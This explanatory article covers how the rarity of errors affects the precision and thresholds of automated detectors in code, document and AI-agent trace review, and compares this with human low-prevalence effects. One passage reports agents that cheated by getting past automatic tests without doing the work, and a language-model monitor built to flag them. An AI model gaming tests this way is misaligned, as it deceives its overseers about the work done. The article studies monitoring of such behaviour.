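# How the frequency of errors affects automated error detectors in code, document and trace review

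## What is a base rate of errors, and how can it reach a detector?

Automated error detection uses software to find mistakes in work by people or other programs. Programmers have long run such tools on source code, and developers now also use language models to check documents and the records that AI models generate as they work. Most of what these tools check is correct. The base rate is the share of items that actually contain an error, and it can range from one in two on a test set to one in several hundred in routine use.

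Human searchers miss a larger share of their targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. If software behaved the same way, a detector that did well on an error-rich test set would miss a larger share of errors in ordinary work, where errors are rarer, and its test scores would not reveal the problem. This can happen only if information about the frequency of errors can reach the detector.

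### Items and detectors

An item is the unit that receives one verdict. In code review, it may be a single change to a program, such as a new function that looks up a customer by inserting the visitor's input directly into a database query. The function passes every ordinary test but lets an attacker send commands to the database. In document review, the item may be a paragraph stating that revenue rose by 12%, from 40 to 46 million, when the correct figure is 15%.

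Trace review examines the work of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in steps and call tools. A trace records the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) presents 148 traces in which human annotators marked the errors. In one, the agent wrote that it would now call its search agent with a detailed task, but the code it ran printed the task without calling the search agent.

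The base rate depends on the item a detector judges. The traces in *TRAIL* contain 1,987 spans, each a single logged operation, and 575 of the spans have at least one error. The base rate is therefore 29% for a detector that judges single spans. It is almost certainly much higher for one that judges whole traces, because the traces average 5.68 errors each.

A detector is any automated checker that reads an item and flags it or passes it. A static analyser applies written rules to source code without running it, and a rule against pasting user input into queries would catch the function above. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to score items, and it flags those that score above a cut-off. A prompted language model receives the item with an instruction in ordinary language and writes a verdict. These last two types overlap, because a language model can also be trained as a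 classifier. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) prompted 22 language models to spot misconduct in other models' answers, code and reasoning, and they also trained a small language model on 153,581 samples to do the same job.

### The four outcomes

Suppose that a detector reads 1,000 code changes, of which 50 are faulty.

| | Detector flags the item | Detector passes the item | Total |
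|---|---|---|---|
| Item contains an error | 42 hits | 8 misses | 50 |
| Item is correct | 152 false alarms | 798 correct passes | 950 |

The base rate in this stream is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The hit rate (machine-learning papers call it recall) is the share of faulty items that the detector flags, 42 out of 50 or 84%, and the miss rate is the other 16%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the detector flags, 152 out of 950, also 16%. Precision is the share of flagged items that contain an error, 42 out of 194 or about 22%.

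Each of the first three rates is calculated within one row of the table. Precision is calculated down a column, which combines counts from different rows, so it changes with the base rate even if the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. If 500 of the thousand changes were faulty, those same rates would give a precision of 84%. A drop in precision when errors become rarer therefore doesn't show that the detector's behaviour has changed.

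All of this requires a reference label, which records the row an item belongs to. The label usually comes from a human judge, and sometimes from the record of a planted error, which a tester inserted on purpose. A test set also has its own base rate, often chosen with little thought for the stream in which the detector will later work. Yang and colleagues paired each of 1,505 faulty samples with a correct answer to the same request, so the base rate in their set is 50%. This design is convenient for measuring miss and false-alarm rates, but precision measured on such a set would be of little use to the operator of a real stream.

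### Evidence and threshold

A detector can miss errors because it cannot tell them from correct work, or because it requires a lot of evidence before it flags anything. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. The theory represents the evidence that an item contains an error as a single number. Faulty items have higher values on average, but the distributions for faulty and correct items overlap, because some correct code looks suspicious and some broken code looks fine. The detector flags an item when its value exceeds a fixed threshold, also called the criterion. The hit rate is the share of faulty items above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items above it.

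Two numbers describe such a detector. Discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the means of the two distributions in units of their standard deviation. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two means. The detector flags items less readily when c is positive than when the threshold is at the midpoint, and more readily when c is negative.

Both follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate if the distributions are normal and equally wide. Let z turn a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Place the mean of the correct items at 0 and the threshold at k. The share of correct items above k is the false-alarm rate, which gives k = −z(false-alarm rate). The faulty items have their mean at d′, and the share of them above k is the hit rate, which gives d′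 − k = z(hit rate). Adding the two equations yields the first formula, and subtracting the midpoint d′/2 from k yields the second:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

For the detector in the table, z(84%) is 0.99 and z(16%) is −0.99, so d′ is about 2 and c is 0, which means the threshold is exactly halfway between the two distributions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* uses the same rates for a person recognising faces, and compares that person with a second who has 98% hits and 50% false alarms. Both have a d′ of about 2, so their memory for faces is about equally good. The second person's average over old and new faces is only 74% correct, against 84% for the first, because their criterion is −1 instead of 0.

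The reverse of that second case matters more when errors are rare. A detector with 50% hits and 2% false alarms also has a d′ of about 2, with c near +1. It misses half of the faulty items, even though it separates faulty from correct work as well as the detector in the table does. A lower threshold would catch most of the items it misses but would also raise more false alarms. A detector with 50% hits and 16% false alarms has the same miss rate, but its d′ is about 1, and no threshold will make it as good as the one with 2% false alarms. Readers need the false-alarm rate as well as the miss rate to tell the two detectors apart.

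Stanislaw and Todorov note that quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in their criterion for calling an item faulty, so remedies for a failing ability to discriminate faulty items from good ones would not have helped. The same distinction can be used to measure language models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to call a tool. One rarely called the tool even where it should have, and the other called it on most examples.

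The formulas assume that the score distributions for faulty and correct items have equal widths. If they don't, d′ varies with the threshold even though the overlap of the distributions stays the same, so a change in threshold alone can look like a change in discrimination. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found unequal widths in all 42 conditions with three language models. The task was factual question answering, and the measure of evidence was the probability that the model gave to its own answer, so the figures do not transfer directly to bugs or faulty traces, but they do make equal widths a poor default assumption. Where a detector gives graded scores, the area under the ROC curve avoids the problem. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one.

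The second caution concerns the small numbers of errors that come with low base rates. A thousand items at a base rate of 1% contain ten faulty ones, and a good detector may catch all ten. The formula then breaks down, because z(100%) is infinite. A common correction, which *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies to language models' refusals, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faulty items before dividing. Ten out of ten becomes 95.5%, while 500 out of 500 becomes 99.9%, a difference of 1.4 in d′. A perfect record therefore looks worse at the lower base rate because there were fewer errors to catch, which is a problem for a study of whether rarity makes detectors worse.

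### Two meanings of "rare error"

An error can be rare because few items in the stream are faulty, or because its kind is uncommon among errors. Either can be true without the other. In a stream where half of all code changes are broken, a bug that appears only when two processes write to the same file at once might account for just one fault in 500. In another stream, only one change in 500 could be broken, with every fault being a missing check for an empty value.

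Errors in traces also vary in kind. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) sorts the errors of research agents by mechanism, including misread constraints, wrongly matched entities, unverified evidence and miscalculations. A detector could be trained on thousands of faulty traces, hardly any of which contain a wrongly matched entity. It would then struggle with that kind of error because it had seen too few examples, even in a stream where most traces were faulty. A separate question is whether a low base rate, meaning that errors of all kinds are rare in the stream, changes how the detector treats the same error.

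### Why the stream cannot move a fixed detector

A fixed detector keeps the same rules or weights, the same instruction and the same cut-off. If its operator also calls it afresh on each item, nothing carries over between calls, and its only input is the instruction and the item. It then flags item x with a probability f(x) that does not depend on the share of faulty items in the stream. For a static analyser, f(x) is 0 or 1, while for a language model that samples its answers at random, it may be in between. The function with the unsafe database query is equally likely to be flagged whether it arrives among a thousand clean changes or a thousand broken ones.

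Any hints an item carries about its surroundings are part of x. A code change, for example, shows something of the project it comes from, and a language model may well be more likely to flag a change in a sloppy project. But f(x) stays the same if the identical change appears in a cleaner stream.

This holds for single items without further assumptions, but extending it to rates requires one. The hit rate is the average of f(x) over the faulty items, so it stays constant when the base rate changes only if the faulty items remain of the same sort. Likewise, the false-alarm rate stays constant only if the correct items remain of the same sort. Statisticians call this condition prior probability shift or label shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) defines it as a change in the shares of the classes while the distribution of features within each class stays constant. *Sequential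 changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) notes that the distribution of a fixed classifier's predictions within each class then stays the same too. The paper's example is dengue fever, diagnosed from measurements such as temperature and white blood cell count. If more patients have dengue this month but the disease affects each of them as before, a fixed test detects the same proportion of those who have it.

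So if a detector's chance of flagging the same item differs between a stream with many errors and one with few, information about the error rate must have reached the detector some other way.

### The routes by which a base rate can act

A classifier that estimates the probability of an error combines the evidence in the item with the share of faulty items among its training examples. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) explains this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining a prior probability with new evidence. If half the training examples were faulty, the classifier still uses 50% as its prior in a stream where one item in 100 is faulty, until somebody retrains it or corrects its scores.

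An operator can state the base rate in the prompt, for example by writing that about 2% of the items contain an error. Only a detector that reads instructions, in practice a language model, can respond to this number, which may be wrong or out of date. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tests this route by comparing the shift in a model's answers with the shift that an ideal observer would make.

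**Earlier items in the context.** When a detector reviews several items in one prompt or conversation, the context for each item includes the earlier items and often the detector's verdicts on them. Laubrock explains that a language model's internal state at any position in the text can draw on all earlier positions but no later ones. A run of clean items can therefore influence the next verdict. Likewise, when a detector judges a step in a trace with the preceding steps in view, those steps can influence its verdict.

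**An operator can adjust the detector.** Someone who learns that errors have become rarer can raise or lower the threshold, or use Bayes' theorem to recompute the scores for the new class shares, as *Shift Happens* (2021) describes. In this case the operator, not the detector, responds to the base rate.

A detector can be exposed to several different base rates through these routes at once. For example, half the items in a language model's training data might have been faulty, its prompt might give an error rate of 10%, and its context might contain twenty clean items, while the true rate in the stream is 1%. A claim that "the base rate" affected the model's verdicts is therefore incomplete unless it is clear which rate is meant.

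### How a changed item mix imitates the effect

The assumption behind label shift often fails in practice because the item mix (the kinds and difficulty of the faulty and correct items) tends to change along with the base rate. For example, if a software team introduces automatic tests, it will catch its crude bugs before review. Fewer faulty changes then reach the detector, and those that do are subtle. The hit rate falls even though f(x) is the same for every item.

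In medicine, this is called the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulate a disease defined by too high a value of some trait, such as blood sugar, which a test measures with a little error. When they lower the average value in the population, fewer people have the disease, and most of those who do are just above the dividing line, where a small measurement error is enough to make the test miss them. Healthy people move further below the line. As the disease becomes rarer, the test's hit rate and false-alarm rate both fall, with swings of about 30% in the simulation, even though the test and its cut-off stay the same.

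A higher threshold would also produce fewer hits and fewer false alarms. When both rates fall, the formula for c gives a higher value, as if the detector's threshold had risen. Dong and colleagues make a related point about language models, that a criterion estimated from yes/no labels is relative to the benchmark's mix of examples, and criteria from different benchmarks have no common zero point.

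## What should change when errors become rare?

When errors become rarer but no harder to find, a fixed detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, but its precision falls. Several other popular scores also change.

### Precision when the detector stays the same

Write π for the base rate in the review stream, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate. Of all the items in the stream, a share πH are faulty and flagged, and a share (1 − π)F are correct and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two, which is Bayes' rule applied to a flag:

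precision = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

The same rule is simpler in odds, meaning the number of faulty items for each correct one:

odds that a flagged item is faulty = [π / (1 − π)] × (H / F)

A flag therefore multiplies the odds of an error by H/F at any base rate. If the odds were tiny before the flag, they may still be small after it.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected traces of agents that cheated on computing tasks by getting past the automatic test without doing the work. They tested a monitor on 3,632 cheating traces and 2,352 legitimate ones, so the base rate of cheating was 61%. The monitor was GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, which read each full trace and scored its suspiciousness from 0 to 1. At the threshold where it flagged 5% of the legitimate traces, it flagged 82% of the cheating ones, so H/F is about 16.5. The table applies these two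 rates to streams with fewer cheats.

| Base rate in the stream | Hits per 100,000 traces | False alarms per 100,000 traces | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (the test set) | 49,982 | 1,965 | 96% |
| 10% | 8,235 | 4,500 | 65% |
| 1% | 824 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 82 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

For half of the flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.8% with the hit rate unchanged. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would have to fall to 0.08%, or about two of the 2,352 legitimate traces, which is too few to measure the rate reliably. The hit rate outside the experiment is also uncertain, because Bercovich and colleagues prompted the cheating with an instruction to look for ways around the test, and agents that cheat unprompted may do so less obviously.

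The items that the detector passes look reassuring largely because errors are rare. At a base rate of 1%, 99.8% of the traces that this monitor passes are legitimate, compared with 99% of all traces.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) examines this problem in software that searches a computer network's logs for signs of intruders. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting the hit rate to 70% lowers that precision only to 58%, so Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate was the limiting factor. At 100 false alarms a day, the most he thought one security officer might be asked to handle, precision would be about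 2%. He had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of control rooms in power stations and factories, which suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

### F1 moves too

Many papers reduce a detector's performance to one number, F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

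Macro-F1 is the average of two such scores, one that treats faulty items as the target and one that treats correct items as the target. Both depend on the base rate through precision. Take a detector with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and change nothing but the share of correct items in the test set:

| Share of correct items | F1, faulty items | F1, correct items | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
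|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 87% |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 90% |

As errors become rarer, macro-F1 rises and then falls, even though the detector treats every item as before. A researcher who tested the detector first on a balanced set and then on one with 90% correct items would see macro-F1 drop from 0.74 to 0.70, and might wrongly conclude that rarity had made the detector worse. If they looked at accuracy instead, they might wrongly conclude that the detector had improved, because accuracy climbs towards 90%, the share of correct items that the detector passes.

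### The best threshold

So far the threshold has stayed where it was. Whether it should depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Suppose that p is the probability that an item is faulty, given the evidence x in it. Flagging the item is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and passing it is a mistake with probability p. Flagging has the lower expected cost when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

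or, in odds, when p / (1 − p) exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal [π / (1 − π)] × L(x). Here L(x) is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be in a faulty item than in a correct one. Moving the base rate to the other side gives the rule:

flag when L(x) > [(1 − π) / π] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

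We write β for the right-hand side. If the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, the rule sets the criterion c to ln β / d′.

Suppose a detector has d′ = 2, and misses and false alarms are equally harmful. When half the items are faulty, β is 1 and c is 0, so the best threshold is midway between the means of the correct and faulty items, and the detector misses 16% of the faulty ones. When 1% of the items are faulty, β is 99 and c is 2.3. The best threshold is then 3.3 standard deviations above the mean of the correct items, and the detector misses about 90% of the faulty ones.

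No other threshold makes fewer mistakes, even though this one misses most faults. Among 10,000 items, 100 of them faulty, it produces 90 misses and 5 false alarms, while the old threshold would produce 16 misses and 1,571 false alarms. Passing every item unread would produce 100 misses, only 5 more mistakes than the detector makes, so the detector is hardly worth running if misses and false alarms are equally bad.

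Treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad is hard to defend when the bug lets an attacker into a database. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 1 again at the 1% base rate. The threshold then stays where it was, the miss rate stays at 16%, and precision is about 5%, or nearly nineteen false alarms for every hit. That is the best result available under this weighting, even though such low precision would look like failure in a product review. We also need to know how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm to tell whether a miss rate that rises as errors become rarer is a sensible response or a serious fault.

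Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a rule of this kind for OpenAI's code reviewer. A finding is worth showing to a developer if the expected saving is larger than the cost of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. If S is the saving from a correct finding, V the cost of checking and D the damage from a wrong one, the condition pS − V − (1 − p)D > 0 works out as

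p > (V + D) / (S + D)

Suppose a correct finding saves ten hours, checking any finding takes one hour, and a false alarm does additional damage equivalent to two hours of work. The reviewer should then post any finding with at least a 25% chance of being right. The base rate doesn't appear separately in this calculation because the probability that a finding is right already accounts for it. When bugs become rarer, the threshold stays at 25%, but a finding needs stronger evidence to reach it.

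OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall for higher precision, reasoning that developers bypass a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues recommend accepting lower precision for higher recall in automatic checks during the training of a code-writing model, where no human has to read the false alarms. One company can therefore need two different thresholds for detectors that are equally good at finding bugs.

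### How operators set thresholds in practice

Few operators know their costs or their base rate well enough to calculate β, so they tend to use simpler rules. One is to fix the false-alarm rate, as in the 5% figure from *Terminal Wrench*. Another is to set an alert budget based on how many items staff can check a day, and flag that many of the highest-scoring items. A third is to choose a target precision and raise the threshold until that share of the flags is correct.

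These rules give quite different results as errors become rarer. The table shows the results for a detector with d′ = 2 when the base rate falls from 10% to 1%.

| Operator's rule | Miss rate at 10% | Miss rate at 1% | Precision at 10% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate of 5% | 36% | 36% | 59% | 11% |
| Budget: flag 5% of all items | 61% | 38% | 79% | 12% |
| Precision of 50% | 27% | 82% | 50% | 50% |
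| Fewest mistakes, equal costs | 54% | 90% | 74% | 67% |

Under the alert budget, the detector misses a smaller share of errors when they are rare, because the number of alerts stays the same while fewer items are faulty, so the threshold falls. Under the precision target, the miss rate triples. Someone who saw only miss rates would find a strong low-prevalence effect in a company using the precision target and the opposite effect in one using the alert budget, although both ran the same detector and differed only in their operators' rules.

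Some operators set a target for recall instead. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested language models as filters on the warnings of static analysers in a large company. The best method was right about 93% of the time, but its recall was below the 90% the company expected, so people still had to check some warnings by hand. A recall target depends only on how the detector treats faulty items. As with a fixed false-alarm rate, the threshold therefore stays the same when the base rate changes, and precision rises or falls with the base rate.

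The operator of a prompted language model often has no numerical threshold to adjust and changes the prompt's wording instead. OpenAI's reviewer can be told to report anything from only the most certain and critical faults to as many findings as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues show that recall and precision trade off across this range. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 34% of developers reported adjusting the tone of the prompt to make AI reviews more precise, and 39% would customise the instructions for different projects or areas of code.

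Rewording a prompt changes the balance between misses and false alarms, but only coarsely. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, could judge if programs met their stated requirements. On one set of programming problems, a prompt that also asked for an explanation cut the number of faulty programs the model accepted from 19 to 0, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. The model therefore raised about 14 extra false alarms for each additional error it caught, so the new prompt is worth using only if a miss is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. With the same number of correct programs but a tenth as many faulty ones, a miss would have to be more than about 140 times as harmful.

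### Adjusting a classifier's scores to a new base rate

A trained classifier that outputs probabilities allows a more exact correction, because an operator can replace the training base rate in its scores with the rate in the stream. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), give the standard procedure. For two classes and in odds, it is

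new odds = old odds × (odds of an error in the stream / odds of an error in the training data)

Suppose half of the training items were faulty and the classifier gives a code change a 90% chance of being faulty, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of the changes under review are faulty, the odds before any evidence are 1 to 99. Multiplying the two gives corrected odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. Only an item with an original score above 99% is still more likely than not to be faulty.

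Correcting the scores and flagging above 50% therefore selects the same items as keeping the old scores and flagging above 99%. The correction doesn't change the order of the items, so the detector separates errors from correct items as well as it did before. It moves the threshold to the best place for cases where misses and false alarms are equally harmful, and it causes the same steep rise in misses as raising the threshold directly. An operator for whom misses are more harmful also has to lower the threshold on the corrected scores.

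The new base rate is often unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the unlabelled stream with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The algorithm starts with the base rate of the training data as its estimate and corrects every score in the stream to the current estimate. It then takes the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate, and repeats these two steps until the estimate settles.

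In one experiment, a small neural network was trained on artificial data with equal classes and then tested at nine base rates from 10% to 90%. Estimating the base rate took no more than five rounds in any run. At a true base rate of 10%, the average estimate was 14.7%, and the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true rate would have given. On medical data where the rarer class made up 20% of the test cases, accuracy rose from 67% to 76% for diabetes and from 68% to 76% for liver disorders, but by less than one percentage point for breast cancer. Correcting towards a lower base rate only lowers the scores for the rare class, so it cannot catch more rare cases. The gains on rare classes therefore came from avoiding false alarms, which accuracy counts as heavily as misses.

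It is doubtful how far this carries over to error rates of 1% or less. The lowest base rate in those tests was 10%, where the estimate was already almost 50% too high. The method also assumes label shift, which doesn't hold if the mix of items changes, and it needs a classifier whose probabilities are close to the true ones. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that EM can make results worse if the probabilities are systematically too high or too low. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* still counts EM among the best methods available, provided the probabilities don't have this bias. Adjusting also reduces accuracy slightly when the base rate hasn't changed, so Saerens and colleagues recommend first running a statistical test for a change.

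The formula is also difficult to apply to scores from language models. The suspiciousness scores in *Terminal Wrench* average 0.18 on legitimate traces, and they have no known base rate to put into the formula. An operator would first have to convert the scores into probabilities, using labelled traces with a known share of cheats.

### What deployed code reviewers achieve

Companies that run AI code reviewers publish figures that resemble precision and are far higher than the 14% calculated above. According to Trębacz and colleagues, developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) reports 38.7% for the software company Atlassian's tool. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), its engineers marked under 1% of findings as incorrect.

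Studies of public projects give a much wider range. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that between 0.9% and 19.2% of valid AI comments led to a change, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of valid human comments. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues classed 71% of 53,086 comments by three AI reviewers as useful, meaning that a person had marked the discussion as resolved or said the problem was fixed.

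Much of this spread comes from what each study counts. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing a fault are separate events. A developer can close a discussion just to tidy up, or ignore a comment that was right. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers who explained why they had left a comment unresolved most often cited incorrect suggestions and deliberate design choices, but only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had received any reply. Anthropic's figure is similarly limited because it can include only the wrong findings that an engineer marked.

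Even if the company figures measured precision accurately, they would not contradict the arithmetic, because things worth reporting are common in code review. Anthropic's reviewer reported findings on 31% of pull requests (proposed code changes) with fewer than 50 changed lines, and on 84% of those with more than 1,000. OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by its coding agent Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change. If each pull request with comments had received only one, about 17% of all the Codex pull requests would have contained something that the author agreed to change. At a base rate of 17%, the *Terminal Wrench* monitor's hit and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 77%. A monitor looking for misconduct that occurs in one trace out of a thousand has a far harder task, and the acceptance rates of code reviewers are a poor guide to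 how it will perform.

Changes in these figures are as hard to interpret as the figures themselves. Atlassian filters comments from its code review tool with a classifier trained to predict whether a comment will lead to a code change. It posts only comments that score above a threshold, which it chose by comparing versions on live users. When Atlassian extended the tool from a few code repositories to all of its own, the share of comments that led to changes fell from about 40% to 33%. Atlassian attributed the drop to narrow training data, and the share returned to about 40% after it retrained the classifier on roughly five times as many comments.

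The drop alone doesn't establish that explanation, though it may well be right. Suppose the filter had always let through useful comments at twice the rate of useless ones. If the share of useful comments among those the language model wrote had fallen from 25% to 20%, the share among posted comments would have fallen from 40% to 33%, even with the filter working exactly as before. Telling the two explanations apart would require the filter's hit rate and false-alarm rate in both sets of repositories. Neither rate can be calculated from the posted comments, because developers don't respond to comments the filter has held back.

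## Why do people miss rare errors?

A fixed detector catches the same share of errors whether they are common or rare, as long as they are equally hard to find, but people miss a larger share when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*) asked observers to look for a tool in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, a little like X-ray images of packed luggage. Observers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

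A base rate of 1% is closer to real screening than the 50% that most laboratory studies use. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) puts the rate in North American breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women. Older research on vigilance had already shown that people overlook rare signals, but those signals appeared only briefly. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on, so a reader who misses a cancer had time to find it.

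Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. A trade-press report, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. Frequency may not explain the whole difference, because readers may have taken more care with the second set if they treated it as a test.

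### How large the effect is

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low base rate, usually between 2% and 5%, with one of about 50%. When targets were rare, the observers' criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their discrimination (d′) fell by an estimated 0.13 standard deviations only, and the data are compatible with no drop at all.

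The shift was larger when the experimenter told observers after every trial whether they had been right. This feedback increased the shift by about one standard deviation, although the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9. When targets are rare, the feedback mostly confirms correct "no" answers, and Caruso and colleagues suggest that this strengthens the expectation of another "no". Feedback summaries at the end of each block had no reliable effect, but all six estimates of that effect came from one publication.

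The 1.8 figure is probably too high because of two weaknesses in the literature. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which often happens when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to use. The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size. Laboratory studies that give feedback on every trial may also overstate the effect in jobs where people seldom learn what they missed, probably including code review.

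### What goes wrong in the search

People may miss a rare target because they adopt a stricter criterion, stop looking too soon, look in the wrong places, or press "no" out of habit. Hit and false-alarm rates alone are not enough to distinguish these causes. Suppose that someone who inspects a whole picture has 90% hits and 10% false alarms, which gives a criterion of 0 and a d′ of 2.6. If they start to inspect only half of each picture, their hits fall to about 45% and their false alarms to about 5%. The calculated criterion rises to 0.9 and d′ falls to 1.5, even though the person judges each inspected object exactly as before.

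Better evidence for a stricter criterion comes from experiments that separate the search from the decision. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which observers had to pick the object that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was there. The low-prevalence effect disappeared. When another team added a second step, in which observers said whether the object they had picked was a target, the effect came back. Ending the search early cannot easily explain misses at that second step, because observers had already picked an object and only had to judge it.

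There is also good evidence that people search for less time when targets are rare. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), 141 students looked for a letter T among 24 similar shapes. Their accuracy, measured as hits minus false alarms, fell from 56% when half of the displays contained a T to 40% when one in ten did. At the lower rate, students who spent longer before answering "absent" tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation is strong, but it compares different people, and patient students may also be better searchers for other reasons.

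Attempts to make people search for longer have mostly failed. Forcing observers to wait before answering did not remove the effect, though they could stop looking during the wait. Using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not remove it either. Without feedback, people may decide how long to search based on their earlier successes. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious, 2022) found that the average time needed to find targets affected how long observers searched before they gave up.

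Guidance directs a searcher's eyes first to objects that share features with the target. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues measured it with an eye tracker while 32 people looked for either a T or an O, each present in 10% of the displays. In the ordinary block, the observers missed 32% of targets, and in a little over half of those cases they had never looked at the target. In another block, the experimenters added probe trials, which are extra displays that always contain a target and end with feedback. Most of the probes showed the same target letter.

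With probes, the share of targets that observers never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. Observers looked earlier at shapes that resembled the letter in most of the probes, but they did not inspect measurably more objects. The share of targets that they looked at but failed to recognise did not change reliably. Frequency can therefore affect where people look as well as how they judge what they see. However, this experiment made targets more frequent, so it did not show directly that visual guidance weakens when targets become rare.

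Guidance of attention also depends on how often each kind of target appears. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of trials from a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the rarest items were also harder to see, that would explain some of the gap.

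Habit is the weakest of the four explanations. After a long run of "no" answers, an observer might press "no" again before noticing that they have seen the target. When an early experiment let observers correct their previous answer, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. Peltier and Becker report that neither they nor another group could replicate this result, and that one of the original researchers later published a low-prevalence effect himself. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, conclude from earlier work that hasty key presses explain misses in some simple searches with few objects, but not in difficult ones.

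### When rarity widens a category

When something becomes rare, people can also become more willing to say they have found it. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple dots blue. They also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and harmless requests as unethical when unethical ones did. Warning people about the change, or paying them to resist it, did not prevent it.

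In signal detection terms, the criterion falls instead of rising, which should mean fewer misses and more false alarms. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared the two effects directly and found that observers became stricter about a rare category with feedback and more lenient without it. Caruso and colleagues suggest this happens because people who keep answering "no" without hearing whether they are right may start to doubt their idea of the target and relax it, while people who hear "correct" after each "no" have no reason to doubt it.

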